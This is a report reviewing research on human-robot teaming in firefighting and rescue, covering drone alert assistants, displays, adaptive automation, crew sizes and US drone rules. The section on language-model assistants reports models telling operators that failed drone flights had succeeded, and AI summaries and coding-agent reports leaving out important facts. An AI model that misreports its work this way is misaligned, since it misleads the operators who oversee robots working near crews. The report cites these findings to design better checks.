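### NASA's assistant for wildfire drone pilots

An assistant can do more than an alert by rating a problem and recommending a response. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested one in a NASA simulation in 2024 (*Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*). Ten certified drone pilots each supervised four small drones mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it. Each pilot flew four 15-minute missions, two with the assistant and two without.

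The assistant rated the risk to the mission from 0 to 100 and showed how it had changed over the previous four minutes. Scores up to 49 were green, 50 to 79 yellow, and 80 or more red. The assistant also sent chat messages when the score changed, and pilots could type "why" to get an explanation. At a score of 50, it recommended an action, such as flying home, and selected the drones concerned, but the pilot had to approve the action.

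In one type of mission, a drone's battery drained unusually fast. The best response was to bring that drone home and give its remaining route to another drone. In the other type, worsening weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery fault | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pilots who acted on the weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
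| Average time to act on the weather | 67 s | 34 s |
| NASA-TLX workload | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Self-rated situation awareness, out of 46 | 27.4 | 27.3 |
| Trust in the automation, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.55 |

Dulchinos and colleagues reported no significant differences in performance, workload, awareness or trust. But the first two rows show a large difference in missed decisions. An exact McNemar test, which compares the same people under two conditions, gives a p-value of 0.008 for the battery fault and 0.06 for the weather. A p-value below 0.05 is usually considered significant. The average response times don't reflect this difference because they exclude pilots who never responded.

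The ratings probably did not change partly because workload was already low, at about 21 to 22, which left the assistant little room to reduce it. Pilots did not find the weather missions harder than the battery ones, and the researchers suspect that the task was too easy for any benefit to show. As in the chat-box experiment, people who missed a problem had no extra work to report and could not lower their awareness ratings for something they had not noticed.

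With only ten pilots, the study also could not reliably show whether the assistant had a modest effect on workload. The workload averages differed by 1.4 points, and each had a standard error of about 2.5. Settling the question would take a larger study with harder missions. It would probably still be a mistake to judge this assistant mainly by workload, because its clearest effect was on whether pilots acted at all.

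The simulation also favoured the assistant, because the researchers had scripted its messages so that it detected every problem and recommended a suitable action. Nine of the ten pilots followed its recommendations in both missions, and the other acted before the recommendation arrived. This shows that they used good advice, but not whether they would have rejected bad advice or noticed a fault that the assistant missed. A service testing such a product should include scenarios where the assistant gives bad advice and scenarios where it misses a fault.

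Pilots generally liked the assistant, and several wanted to see its reasons without having to ask. That would help, because a score of 60 could mean that one drone has a weak battery or that all four are losing visibility. The alert should first give the problem, the drones affected and the time left, and then the score.

Operators' good opinions of an assistant can also be misleading. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators on search-and-rescue tasks thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with software advising them and 6.83 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it measures their confidence, not how many drones they could supervise.

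### Touch signals and visual displays

Operators may miss a visual alert while looking at another screen, and overloaded operators can fail to hear alarms. Alerts can also use touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* reports an experiment in which 18 people monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on it. Participants used screens alone, a vibrating vest alone, or both. The vest had 40 small motors, and the position of each one-second vibration showed where a vehicle was coming from.

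| Self-rated awareness | Screens | Vest | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring a drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

Adding a vibrating vest to screens, or using the vest alone, significantly raised awareness without significantly changing workload. But people's ratings of how well they understood the situation improved significantly over screens alone only when they had both. A vibration can direct an operator's attention to the left, but the operator needs a picture to see whether the danger is a helicopter or smoke.

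These results are promising but provide little evidence about missed decisions. Participants reported how many vehicles were approaching and from where, but the analysis used their ratings rather than the accuracy of those reports. A sound also announced every hazard, so the vest never had to attract attention by itself. In early trials, sweeping vibrations confused people when there were several hazards, and vibrations at single points worked better. A sensible first design for four wildfire drones would assign each drone one point on the body.

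Communicating with people at the scene requires different design choices. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, draws on interviews with Thai firefighters and on field trials. Firefighters found lights on a drone easy to interpret, but spoken messages often added to their overload. They preferred updates from a dedicated pilot, partly because an automatic message might leave out important context. The researchers recommend changing channels to suit the conditions, for example using short alerts or vibration in loud surroundings, and showing a countdown when a person may need to take over.

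The order of information can matter as well as the channel. An experiment with 12 Japanese firefighters tested checklists on the screen of a simulated robot. One version began with items that were easy to see and recognise, then moved to harder ones with more explanation. A second showed groups of items in an arbitrary order, and a third showed everything at once. The firefighters used each version to scout a fire among apartment buildings and to choose where a robot should spray water at a hydrogen leak in a refinery.

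The staged checklist helped mainly at the refinery, where the firefighters lacked experience. They considered more of the relevant points with it than with either of the other versions. When scouting the more familiar apartment fire, they did not consider significantly more points with it, but their workload was higher with the arbitrary order than with the staged one. This supports giving novices a few prompts at a time in a sensible order. However, the scores were based on what firefighters said they had checked, not on whether they had put the robot in a good place.

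A clear map can also give operators too much confidence. In *Establishing Human Situation Awareness Using a Multi-Modal Operator Control Unit*, Larochelle, Kruijff and colleagues had three firefighters in Dortmund use a robot to explore a staged tunnel accident in January 2011. The screen combined video with a map, and the firefighters' sketches mostly placed objects within a metre of their real positions. All three denied that they had sometimes lost track of what was going on, but two of them found only one of the five victims each, and the third found two. The robot's cameras were 50 centimetres above the ground, which made it hard to see into the cars. Marking the car interiors that nobody had seen might have helped more than making the map more accurate.

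Displays can change what operators do without changing their workload. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality display, which places images of the robots' surroundings in the user's view, with ordinary remote control. Workload was almost identical, at 2.43 and 2.48 out of 5. But people using the mixed-reality display tended to send robots to different areas, while those using remote control often dealt with one robot at a time.

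Firefighters consulted by Larochelle and colleagues wanted a screen they could read in sunlight or darkness and use with gloves on. In *FAR*, Schrön, Heisel and Pfleging propose a design, not yet tested, that shows a ranked list of hazards beside a few large physical buttons, including one to reject an item and one to restart the assessment. They also warn that the assistant would base its risk estimates on its first reading of the scene, so an early mistake would carry over into later advice.

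### Assistants based on language models

Language models, the software behind chatbots, let an operator give instructions in ordinary words and receive written summaries. They are especially attractive for swarms, where entering every route by hand takes time. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), a language model combined with formal rules about the order of tasks cut non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds. Experts used the interactive features more often than non-experts and produced better plans, which suggests that some of the time saved is worth spending on checks.

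*An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) gives stronger evidence for having people check a language model's plans. When a language model planned the search directly, the drones covered an average of 71.3% of the area, and coverage varied widely between runs. A more structured system covered 92.3% by itself and 96.2% when people reviewed its plans and made brief corrections. People planning by hand reached 94.8%, so the system with human review had only a small advantage in coverage.

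Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026), in *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, tested an assistant that interprets images as well as text. Seven people monitored a simulated drone for about five minutes, with and without its guidance. With the assistant, their average rating for mental demand fell from 2.29 to 1.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, and frustration fell from 2.86 to 1.86. As in the NASA study, the workload was already low without the assistant. Participants rated its reliability and predictability at 4.64. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed more events, or what they did when the assistant was wrong.

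High trust in an assistant is a concern because the assistant can report success when a robot has failed. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) examined 124 failed flights in which language models commanded drones. In 62 of these, the model reported success to the operator. The models also kept time badly. When asked to hold a drone in place for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of that time in only 26 of 110 trials. Systems should therefore use the flight record to confirm that a task is complete, and ordinary software rather than a language model to run the countdown for an unanswered request.

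### When a summary leaves something out

Unlike a false statement, an omission in a summary gives the operator nothing to check. Suppose a wildfire assistant writes, "All four drones are following the fire edge. No new spot fires." Both sentences are true, but for three minutes smoke has blocked the heat camera on drone two, which is supposed to be watching the ground behind the crew. The operator reads that there are no new fires and moves on to something else, so the area goes unwatched without anyone deciding that it should.

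Evidence from other fields suggests that such omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patients' records in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only five invented statements. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measured how much supervisors could learn from the progress reports of AI programs that write software. The reports contained enough to answer 52.0% of questions about the state of the work. The programs could answer 93.6% when asked directly, but a supervisor would have had to know what to ask.

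People also tend to miss what AI-written text leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions. If a drone summary left out one important event in ten and the operator noticed a quarter of the omissions, 7.5% of important events would go unseen, even if the operator was fully alert.

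A model's instructions can cause it to omit important information. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written medical cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, they mentioned the dangerous finding in only 8% to 53% of cases. When told to report nothing except the nodule, they never mentioned it. The effect was weaker in driving scenarios with more obvious hazards, and one leading model in a wider set kept reporting the danger anyway.

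These models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date. A drone assistant told to report only the position of the fire edge might still leave out a person walking towards it. In a smaller test of 24 cases, Shin found that a separate check with an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. A second model could similarly look for anything that might endanger someone, although it would probably add false alarms.

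It is less clear how often omissions lead to worse decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that had stored a user's preference for short answers. The share of harmful plans rose from 20% to at most 23%, but AI models, not people, read the answers and made the plans, and they filled gaps from general knowledge. A drone operator can't use general knowledge to work out which road a drone detected as blocked two minutes ago.

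The safest approach is to show essential information in a fixed panel instead of the assistant's summary. Ordinary software can fill the panel with each drone's battery level, the age of its last usable picture, and every unanswered request. In the smoke example, the panel would show that drone two's last clear heat image was three minutes old, whatever the assistant wrote. The summary can then explain the situation and link each statement to the pictures that support it.

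A service can also use its planted events to test an assistant, by recording whether each one appears in the summary. Some of these events should be gaps in coverage, such as a blocked camera or a room no robot has entered.

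## Shifting control between operator and robot as workload changes

Better alerts and displays leave the operator with the same jobs, but the robots could take over some of them when the operator has too many and give them back when the work slows down. Researchers call this adaptive automation, in which the system changes its own share of the work, often in response to the operator's workload. It might prevent misses caused by overload or underload, but every transfer interrupts the operator, and a badly timed one can cause a miss.

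### Who starts a transfer, what triggers it and what moves

In the simplest arrangement, only the operator can give work to the robot or take it back. *What to Automate* (2013) calls this adaptable automation and gives an aircraft's autopilot as an example. At the other extreme, only the software can transfer work between operator and robot. In mixed-initiative control, both the operator and the software can do so.

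Software can trigger a transfer of control based on events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiological signals, a model of the operator, or a combination of these (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009, *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*). For robots, a useful event is arrival at a particular location.

| Trigger | Wildfire example | Main weakness |
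|---|---|---|
| Event | The wind shifts | Someone has to foresee it, and the operator may be coping |
| Location | A drone comes close to the crew | It is unrelated to how busy the operator is |
| Performance | A request has used half its time | The problem has already begun |
| Body signals | Several high workload estimates in a row | Stress or heat can cause them |
| Model | Four drones and an open radio call should be too much | People differ |

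The service also has to decide which work can shift between the operator and the robots. This could be steering one robot, all the routine work for four drones, or a single choice such as whether to make a detour. Decisions that the service has reserved for a person should stay with a person, however busy the operator is. At the wildfire, the drones could take over managing batteries and planning routes, but a person would still have to confirm a spot fire.

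### A control loop with two thresholds

Suppose managing batteries and routes adds 15 points to the operator's workload, on a scale from 0 to 100. With a single threshold of 60, the drones would take over this work when the workload reached 62, and it would fall to 47. The system would then hand the work straight back, raising the workload to 62 again.

A lower threshold for returning work stops this cycle. If the system waits until the workload is below 40, giving the work back raises it to 55 at most, which is still under 60. The gap between the two thresholds therefore has to be larger than the load of the work that moves. A loop for the wildfire operator could run like this:

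1. Every five seconds, the system estimates the operator's workload and checks how long each request has waited.
2. If three estimates in a row are 60 or higher, or a request has used half its time, the system picks a routine job that the drones can do by themselves.
3. It announces the job and the reason, aloud and on the screen. The operator has ten seconds to refuse, and otherwise the drones take over.
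4. The system then makes no further transfer for two minutes, although the operator can reverse this one at any time.
5. Once the workload has stayed below 40 for a minute and no request is open, the system offers the job back. The drones keep it until the operator accepts.
6. If the operator has given no input for ten minutes, the system offers a useful extra job. If there is no answer within two minutes, it alerts a colleague.

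If the operator does not reply, the drones can take over a job but cannot hand one back, because an overloaded operator may be too busy to reply and an unprepared one should not receive work by default. The numbers are starting points to try in exercises.

Now suppose the wind shifts and four requests arrive together, including one from a drone whose battery is so low that the operator must decide within 60 seconds.

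| Time | Estimated workload | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 45 | The four requests arrive |
| 30 s | 54 | The battery request has used half its time, so the system announces that the drones will take over batteries and routes |
| 40 s | 61 | The operator is on the radio and does not object. The drones take over, and the one with the low battery flies home |
| 2 min | 50 | The operator has answered a question about the road and confirmed a spot fire. The drones keep the routine work |
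| 6 min | 38 | The estimates have just fallen below 40 |
| 7 min | 36 | No request is open, so the system offers the work back and the operator accepts |
| 8 min | 51 | Nothing changes, because the workload is below 60 |

The unanswered request triggered the transfer before the workload estimate could. If the transfer had depended on the estimate alone, the third high reading would have come at 50 seconds and the drones would have taken over at 60, just as the deadline passed.

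When workload is low, as on a quiet night watch, the system hands some control back to the operator. After ten minutes without input, it asks the operator to choose the next area for the drones to inspect. While choosing, the operator may notice that nobody has checked the ground behind the crew for a while. If the wind then shifts and workload rises, the drones can take this job back as they do others. The system uses the time since the last input because workload estimates from body signals and speech are least reliable when workload is low. If the operator was already watching closely, the question takes only a few seconds of their time.

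### Tests with a single robot

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested the version in which the operator makes every transfer of control by pressing a button. Twenty-three people sent a simulated robot through a maze and back. The researchers impaired the robot's driving in one area by adding noise to its laser sensor, and the operator's driving in another by having them compare pictures of rotated objects.

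| Averages | Person always drove | Robot always drove | Person chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 430 s | 484 s | 414 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Runs were fastest when participants could choose whether they or the robot drove, and had as few collisions as when the robot drove by itself. Choosing also took more effort than leaving the driving to the robot, and participants called it "more stressful and demanding", though more fun. The maze favoured switching because it caused trouble for the robot and the person at different times, as many real missions do.

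Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, then added software that could also switch. It compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal driver would manage on a clear route, and smoothed the shortfall over time:

New error = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × previous error

The software switched modes when the error reached about 0.07 metres per second. The largest possible shortfall was 0.1, so if the robot stopped, the error would reach this level after 20 readings, while a pause of five readings would bring it to only 0.027. The researchers chose these settings to match when people had switched in the earlier experiment. The software did not switch while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably trying to get it out of trouble.

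In the first of two experiments, 16 of the earlier participants returned to the same simulated maze. In the second, 12 people sent a real robot around a corridor and offices in Birmingham to find hazard signs and stuffed animals representing victims, and sketched what they found on a floor plan.

| Averages | Only the operator could switch | Either could switch | Only the software could switch | Person always drove |
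|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | 419 s | 374 s | 392 s | – |
| Simulation: NASA-TLX | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Simulation: switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 | – |
| Real robot: time | 328 s | 350 s | – | 366 s |
| Real robot: NASA-TLX | 25.9 | 29.9 | – | 38.9 |
| Real robot: switches | 9.1 | 15.1 | – | – |

In the simulation, people were faster and reported less workload when the software could also switch control. However, their runs with the button alone came from the experiment seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. With the real robot, the researchers varied the order of the conditions, and the advantage disappeared. People were slightly, but not significantly, faster with the button alone, and only in that condition were they significantly faster than when driving by hand.

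### Tests in which automation followed performance or workload

Parasuraman and colleagues studied a busier job, in which participants identified targets from a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered radio messages, and reported when an icon moved on a map. They worked without automation, with software that recognised targets for them throughout, or with an adaptive version that tracked how many of the icon movements each person noticed and turned on target recognition only if accuracy fell below a threshold.

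Permanent and adaptive automation both improved people's change detection and situation awareness, and reduced their workload. Adaptive automation did significantly better than permanent automation on change detection and workload. Change detection is an attractive trigger because it is close to what a fire service cares about. But a system at a real fire could not plant changes to measure it, and would have to use something like the time operators take to answer routine calls.

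The timing of the changes is less certain to have caused the benefit, since any change in the automation might renew a person's attention. In a later drone simulation, the automation changed with performance for one group and on a schedule for another, and the groups' performance did not differ significantly. In the robot game by Angelotti and colleagues, software that chose when to switch control did not reduce workload compared with switching at random.

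Heard and colleagues used live workload estimates to decide when to shift tasks between a person and software. Their 18 participants did an expanded version of a NASA aviation test that involved no robots. They kept a target centred, corrected warning lights and gauges, managed fuel and answered radio requests, walking between four screens. The software predicted each person's overall score a minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction fell below 0.70 or three workload estimates in a row showed overload, the software automated every task the person was not working on. It returned the tasks if the prediction rose above 0.85 or three estimates in a row showed underload.

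The system could also change how people communicated with it. For example, it could let them set the radio by voice instead of walking to the radio screen. Ten people worked without any adaptation. The other eight each tried the full system and one of its two halves.

| During overload | No adaptation | Software took over tasks | Software changed communication | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings corrected in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
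| Time with fuel in range | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
| Time to answer the radio | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Overall score | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Letting people speak seems to have helped about as much as taking tasks away from them. A fire service could try speech first, because it leaves the operator in control of everything. However, the comparison is biased toward speech, because the software only detected that a person was talking and assumed they had said the right frequency. Unexpectedly, using both methods gave a lower overall score than using either alone. This could be chance, since there were so few people in each condition, but two kinds of change at once may also be harder to follow. The overall scores are also not exactly comparable, because each covered only the tasks active at the time.

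During overload, people with the adaptive system rated their workload at 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7 for people without it. The system did not significantly raise workload during underload. The researchers explain that it could hand back only the target-centring task, since software cannot create radio calls or faults for someone to deal with. A fire service has the same problem on a quiet night, so the loop above offers work that is useful in itself.

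*Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy* (Abioye, Landowska and colleagues, 2024) proposes a display for operators of robot swarms that would simplify itself when blood flow in the front of the brain indicates high workload. The researchers tested the sensor on one member of their team, who assigned simulated drones to tasks one at a time and then in clusters. The readings showed a trend towards more activity in a region linked to working memory and decisions, but the display did not yet respond to them. The test therefore checked the equipment and provides no evidence that adapting to brain readings helps operators.

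### Wrong estimates

Heard and colleagues waited for three estimates in a row so that one odd reading would not trigger a transfer. The overlap between estimates weakens this safeguard. Each estimate covers 30 seconds, so three taken five seconds apart share 20 seconds of data, and a burst of shouting over a noisy pump could raise all three. Estimates taken 30 seconds apart would not overlap, but the third would come a minute after the first.

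Transferring work to the robots may not help even when the software correctly detects that the operator is overloaded. In the exercise with more than 100 robots, the longest overload that Adams and colleagues recorded came while the commander was trying to send orders through a failing network. More automation would not have repaired the network, and a transfer would have given the commander another change to track. Some transfers will always be unnecessary, so the software should transfer only tasks for which an unnecessary transfer does little harm.

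### Conflicts over control

In the experiment with the real robot, the operator and the software sometimes reversed each other's switches between manual and automatic driving. Some participants drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or needed time to get past a box that narrowed a doorway. The software detected only that the robot was not making progress, so it switched to automatic driving. The participants had not finished, so they switched back.

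When either the operator or the software could switch control, an average run had 15.1 switches, 11.7 by the operator and 3.4 by the software. Operators made 9.1 when only they could switch, using a button. The 2.6 extra switches are about what one would expect if operators were reversing most of the software's decisions. Runs in which the software switched more often took longer (correlation 0.68). Chiou and colleagues point out that the conflict could have slowed people down, or that people who were already struggling could have set off the software more often. Several participants found the software intrusive, although many said it had sometimes switched sensibly.

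The software already waited a couple of seconds between switches, which was too short because a person may need much longer to finish reading a sign. But Heard and colleagues note that if a system reconsiders only every five minutes, an operator can be overloaded for that whole time. The two-minute wait in the wildfire loop is a compromise, and its exact length matters less than the operator's ability to reverse a transfer immediately.

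Software can avoid some conflicts by checking whether the operator has recently moved the joystick. A robot may make no progress because its operator is busy with the radio or because the operator is steering it slowly through a doorway, and recent joystick movement would distinguish the two. But in the low-battery experiment by Dehais and colleagues, participants were actively steering when the robot turned back, and turning back was the right action. A service therefore needs a short list of cases in which the robot keeps control, such as an imminent collision or a battery at its reserve. In all other cases the operator's command should take priority, and the screen should show which rule applies.

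### Surprise transfers

An operator who doesn't notice that control has shifted may keep steering a robot that is driving itself, or fail to steer one that needs it. An on-screen notice of the shift is easy to miss when something else happens on the screen. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment with a military map in which people detected 79% of changes in an icon's position, but only 37% when a distraction, such as a closing window, occurred at the same time. Chiou and colleagues announced shifts of control with an alarm, a spoken message and an on-screen notice together.

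A system that asks the operator before shifting a task may work better than one that only announces the shift. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators did a desktop simulation with four aviation tasks. The system calculated their workload from the tasks in progress. When the workload rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce it most. When the workload fell below a lower limit, the system chose a task to return to the pilot. In some runs it only suggested the transfer, by changing the colour of a switch. In others it made the transfer itself, and the pilots could not reverse it.

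| Scores, averaged for each version of the display | Pilots decided | System decided |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation, out of 1 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Knowledge of current readings, out of 1 | 0.51–0.60 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Radio task, out of 100 | 62–77 | 41–48 |

Pilots understood the situation much better when they made the decision themselves, and who decided did not significantly change their overall workload. One of the questions about understanding asked which tasks had been automatic in the previous round, which someone who had just pressed the switches would almost certainly know. That probably exaggerates the difference, though an operator does need to know who is doing what after a transfer. The pilots were somewhat worse at reporting current readings when they made the decisions, perhaps because each suggestion took their eyes off the instruments.

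Vogl and colleagues recommend asking for consent before transferring control by default, and forcing transfers only in emergencies. They also recommend hiding the panel that explained the system's reasons when work is demanding, because it added to the pilots' workload. However, pilots scored higher on predicting what would happen next with the panel (0.54 to 0.72) than without it (0.21 to 0.36). A single line giving the reason for a transfer might keep some of that benefit with much less to read.

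### Work that comes back at the worst moment

Robots tend to need help when conditions are bad, which is also when the operator is busiest. Smoke can block a ground robot's sensors just as the incident commander starts asking questions on the radio. The experiments by Chiou and colleagues did not test this combination, because the sensor noise and the picture task were in different parts of the maze. The operator was therefore free to take over whenever the robot performed poorly.

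Workload rules can also return work to the operator too early. The system by Heard and colleagues returned every automated task when the operator's predicted score rose above 0.85, but the score may be high only because the software is doing those tasks. The rules could also conflict if an operator had a high predicted score while three estimates in a row showed overload, because one rule would return work and the other would take it away. A service should give overload priority and return one task at a time.

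When a robot can no longer drive itself, a service can treat this like any other unanswered request, with a safe default and a second person to call. Before accepting control, the operator should see where the robot is, why it stopped and what has changed since they last steered it. In the study by Hussain and colleagues, hands-off drivers took 8.5 seconds on average to start steering, even though they had a view of the road.

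### When the operator should choose

The evidence for adaptive automation mostly shows that it works better than a fixed arrangement. Parasuraman and colleagues compared it with no automation and with permanent automation, and Heard and colleagues compared it with a system that did not adapt to workload. Neither study included a group that could shift the same work at will with a button. Among the studies here, only those by Chiou and colleagues and by Vogl and colleagues directly compared switching by software with switching by the operator. In the simulated maze, results were better when the software could switch control, though practice may explain the difference. The button worked at least as well with the real robot, and pilots who made the switching decisions themselves understood more and did better on the radio task.

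A fire service should probably begin with a button that lets the operator switch control modes. It is cheaper than automatic switching, needs no sensors, and does not fail when an estimate is wrong. Operators need enough practice to use it well. In the 2016 experiment, Chiou and colleagues tested people only after they had completed a training course in all three modes without a collision.

A button for transferring control does not help an operator who has not noticed the problem, has lost the radio link or has collapsed. Operators who are fixed on one video or have fallen asleep are also unlikely to press it. Software can help in these cases by suggesting a transfer, then making it if nobody answers and the service has approved the job in advance. However, this backup can encourage operators to neglect a robot. One participant in the simulated maze said that even a robot they ignored completely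 would still do something meaningful, but this is less reassuring when the robot is working beside a crew.

Before paying for automatic transfers, a service can run an exercise that compares the button alone, the button with suggestions, and the full loop. Operators should try the three arrangements in different orders, with the same number of planted events in each. The exercise should include a robot that fails while its operator is busy, and the service should measure workload and count missed decisions and reversed transfers.

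## Staffing and training the crew

An overloaded operator can pass some of the work to another person rather than to a robot. But a second person also adds work, because the two have to agree on who controls which robot and keep each other informed.

### The roles around a robot

A robot mission involves four roles, though one person may fill more than one.

| Role | Watches | Decides |
|---|---|---|
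| Driver or pilot | The robot's position, battery and surroundings | How the robot moves and when it turns back |
| Sensor reader | Video, heat images and other readings | Whether a warm patch is a fire or a shape is a person |
| Safety observer | The robot and the people near it, directly if possible | When to stop the robot |
| Incident commander | The whole response | Where to search next and when to pull crews out |

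The commander uses what the robot finds but must run the whole incident, so a service should not count the commander as part of the robot's crew.

A safety observer also gives the operator less to worry about. In the Brisbane search missions, one operator told Robinson and colleagues that having safety staff near the robots meant they could "offload that worry to them". A ground robot on a cable may need another person to handle the cable. At the World Trade Center in 2001, this was a full-time job, and 54% of the work involved moving the robot to a better position or recovering it.

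### Murphy and Burke's rule for crew size

Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied rescue robots in the field, proposed a rule for crew size. It appears in *The Safe Human-Robot Ratio*, their chapter in a book edited by Barnes and Jentsch (2010):

People = vehicles + payloads + 1

A payload is equipment, such as a camera, that someone has to operate or interpret during the mission. One drone with one camera therefore needs three people: one for the drone, one for the camera, and a safety officer.

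Flights after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 support this figure. Over eight days, a team used a small helicopter drone to inspect damaged buildings from a few metres away. The team concluded that flying safely so close to buildings took a pilot, a specialist to take the pictures, and a flight director to oversee safety and keep track of the whole situation. Murphy's own research centre ran the flights, so they are the origin of the rule rather than an independent test of it.

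The rule was also a response to other research. According to *Gnirut* (2018), Murphy and Burke complained that researchers often ignored safety and assumed that fewer people per robot was better.

A 16-hour rescue drill in Miami helps explain why one person is often too few. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, analysed what five operators said to their teammates while driving robots by remote control. The robots moved only 51% of the time. They stood still for the rest, and about half of what the operators said was about seeing or understanding the situation. The journal version (2004) reports that operators spent more time gathering information than navigating.

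Operators also struggled to fit the robot's view into what they already knew about the site. Only 16% of their statements described the state of the surroundings or connected what they saw with earlier information. They asked teammates for help, and Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team. The percentages are rough because they come from only five operators, but they suggest that operators would still have much of their work to do if the robot drove itself.

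The Miami exercise did not test whether a second person helps find more victims. Burke (2006), in *RSVP*, came closer with 25 pairs of rescue workers who searched rubble for mannequins, with and without sharing the robot's view, at exercises in California and New Jersey. Sharing the view predicted finding more mannequins, but the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and differed between the two sites. Sharing did not predict how well pairs mapped the search afterwards or how observers rated their communication and awareness, so it is unclear whether better shared awareness explains the extra finds.

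Partners who worked side by side and partners who worked apart did not differ significantly in the number they found. A sensor reader could therefore plausibly work away from the driver if both can see the video.

Some accounts credit a second operator with a ninefold improvement in performance. This figure may come from the earlier finding that operators with good situation awareness were nine times more likely to spot victims. That is a different claim, and it does not show that better awareness led to more finds, because an easy search could have improved both.

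### Crew size for more autonomous robots

Under Murphy and Burke's rule, four wildfire drones with a heat camera each would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people. A crew that large is hard to justify if the drones plan their own routes. Murphy and Burke also describe how to reduce the number by listing what each person has to look at and then asking which roles one person could combine or software could take over.

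In the wildfire example, four pilots would all watch the same map and seldom steer, so one supervisor could replace them. On a quiet night, that supervisor could also check the heat images. But when the wind shifts, the routes and images need attention at once, which is a good reason for a separate sensor reader. The safety observer has to watch the sky and the ground crew, so cannot easily monitor the map or the images as well. The crew would therefore be three people, the same as for a single drone with a camera. A service should test such a crew in an exercise before relying on it.

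Aviation researchers have not settled on a ratio either. Samantha Emerson, who leads the project, says in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA awards Aptima contract to help define safe human-to-UAV ratios* that there is no systematic method for setting one. She told Urban Air Mobility News that the ideal ratio depends on more than the number of aircraft. *Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, a review of recommended ratios, starts from a team of highly able operators with separate roles.

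Several experienced people have suggested that one operator can handle at most about four robots. Aerospace America describes NASA research in which operators could focus on only one issue at a time, and quotes a consultant who understood from the researchers that more than four aircraft would be a problem. One of the Brisbane operators also named four as the limit for a half-hour mission. These opinions concern different jobs, but they are close to the earlier queueing estimate for the wildfire drones.

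### US rules on drones per pilot

In the United States, the standard rules for small drones have allowed each pilot to fly only one drone at a time. This limit, set in section 107.35, also restricted public-safety flights, according to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The FAA can waive the limit under section 107.200 if an applicant shows that the operation would be safe. Flying beyond the pilot's sight and flying without the usual visual observers involve other sections, so a waiver for one of these does not automatically allow several drones per pilot. One project's safety case for supervising several drones covered:

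- how the drones behave normally and when something goes wrong
- what displays, alerts and controls the operator has
- what equipment each drone carries
- procedures before and during flight, with a checklist for each location
- the operator's qualifications and training
- how the organisation manages safety and quality

A fire service could use the same list even where no regulator asks for it. Government fire departments have also been able to fly drones as public aircraft under an FAA certificate, provided they follow its conditions.

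These rules have been changing. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Earlier that year, NASA (2025) published a working group's ideas on what could follow such a rule. The group looked for ways to reduce or remove the need for air traffic control services, because a person supervising several drones would struggle to talk to controllers by radio. A service should check the rules in force and the wording of its own waiver before giving a pilot a second drone. Permission to fly four drones does not prove that a particular operator can supervise four at a fire.

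### Sharing robots or dividing them

Two operators can each control their own robots or share control of all of them. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey tested both arrangements on 24 pairs of people, mostly students and strangers to each other. Each pair looked for victims through the cameras of 24 simulated robots that explored by themselves. In half the pairs, each person had 12 robots and could not see the other's video. In the other half, both people could see the video from every robot and take over any robot their partner was not driving.

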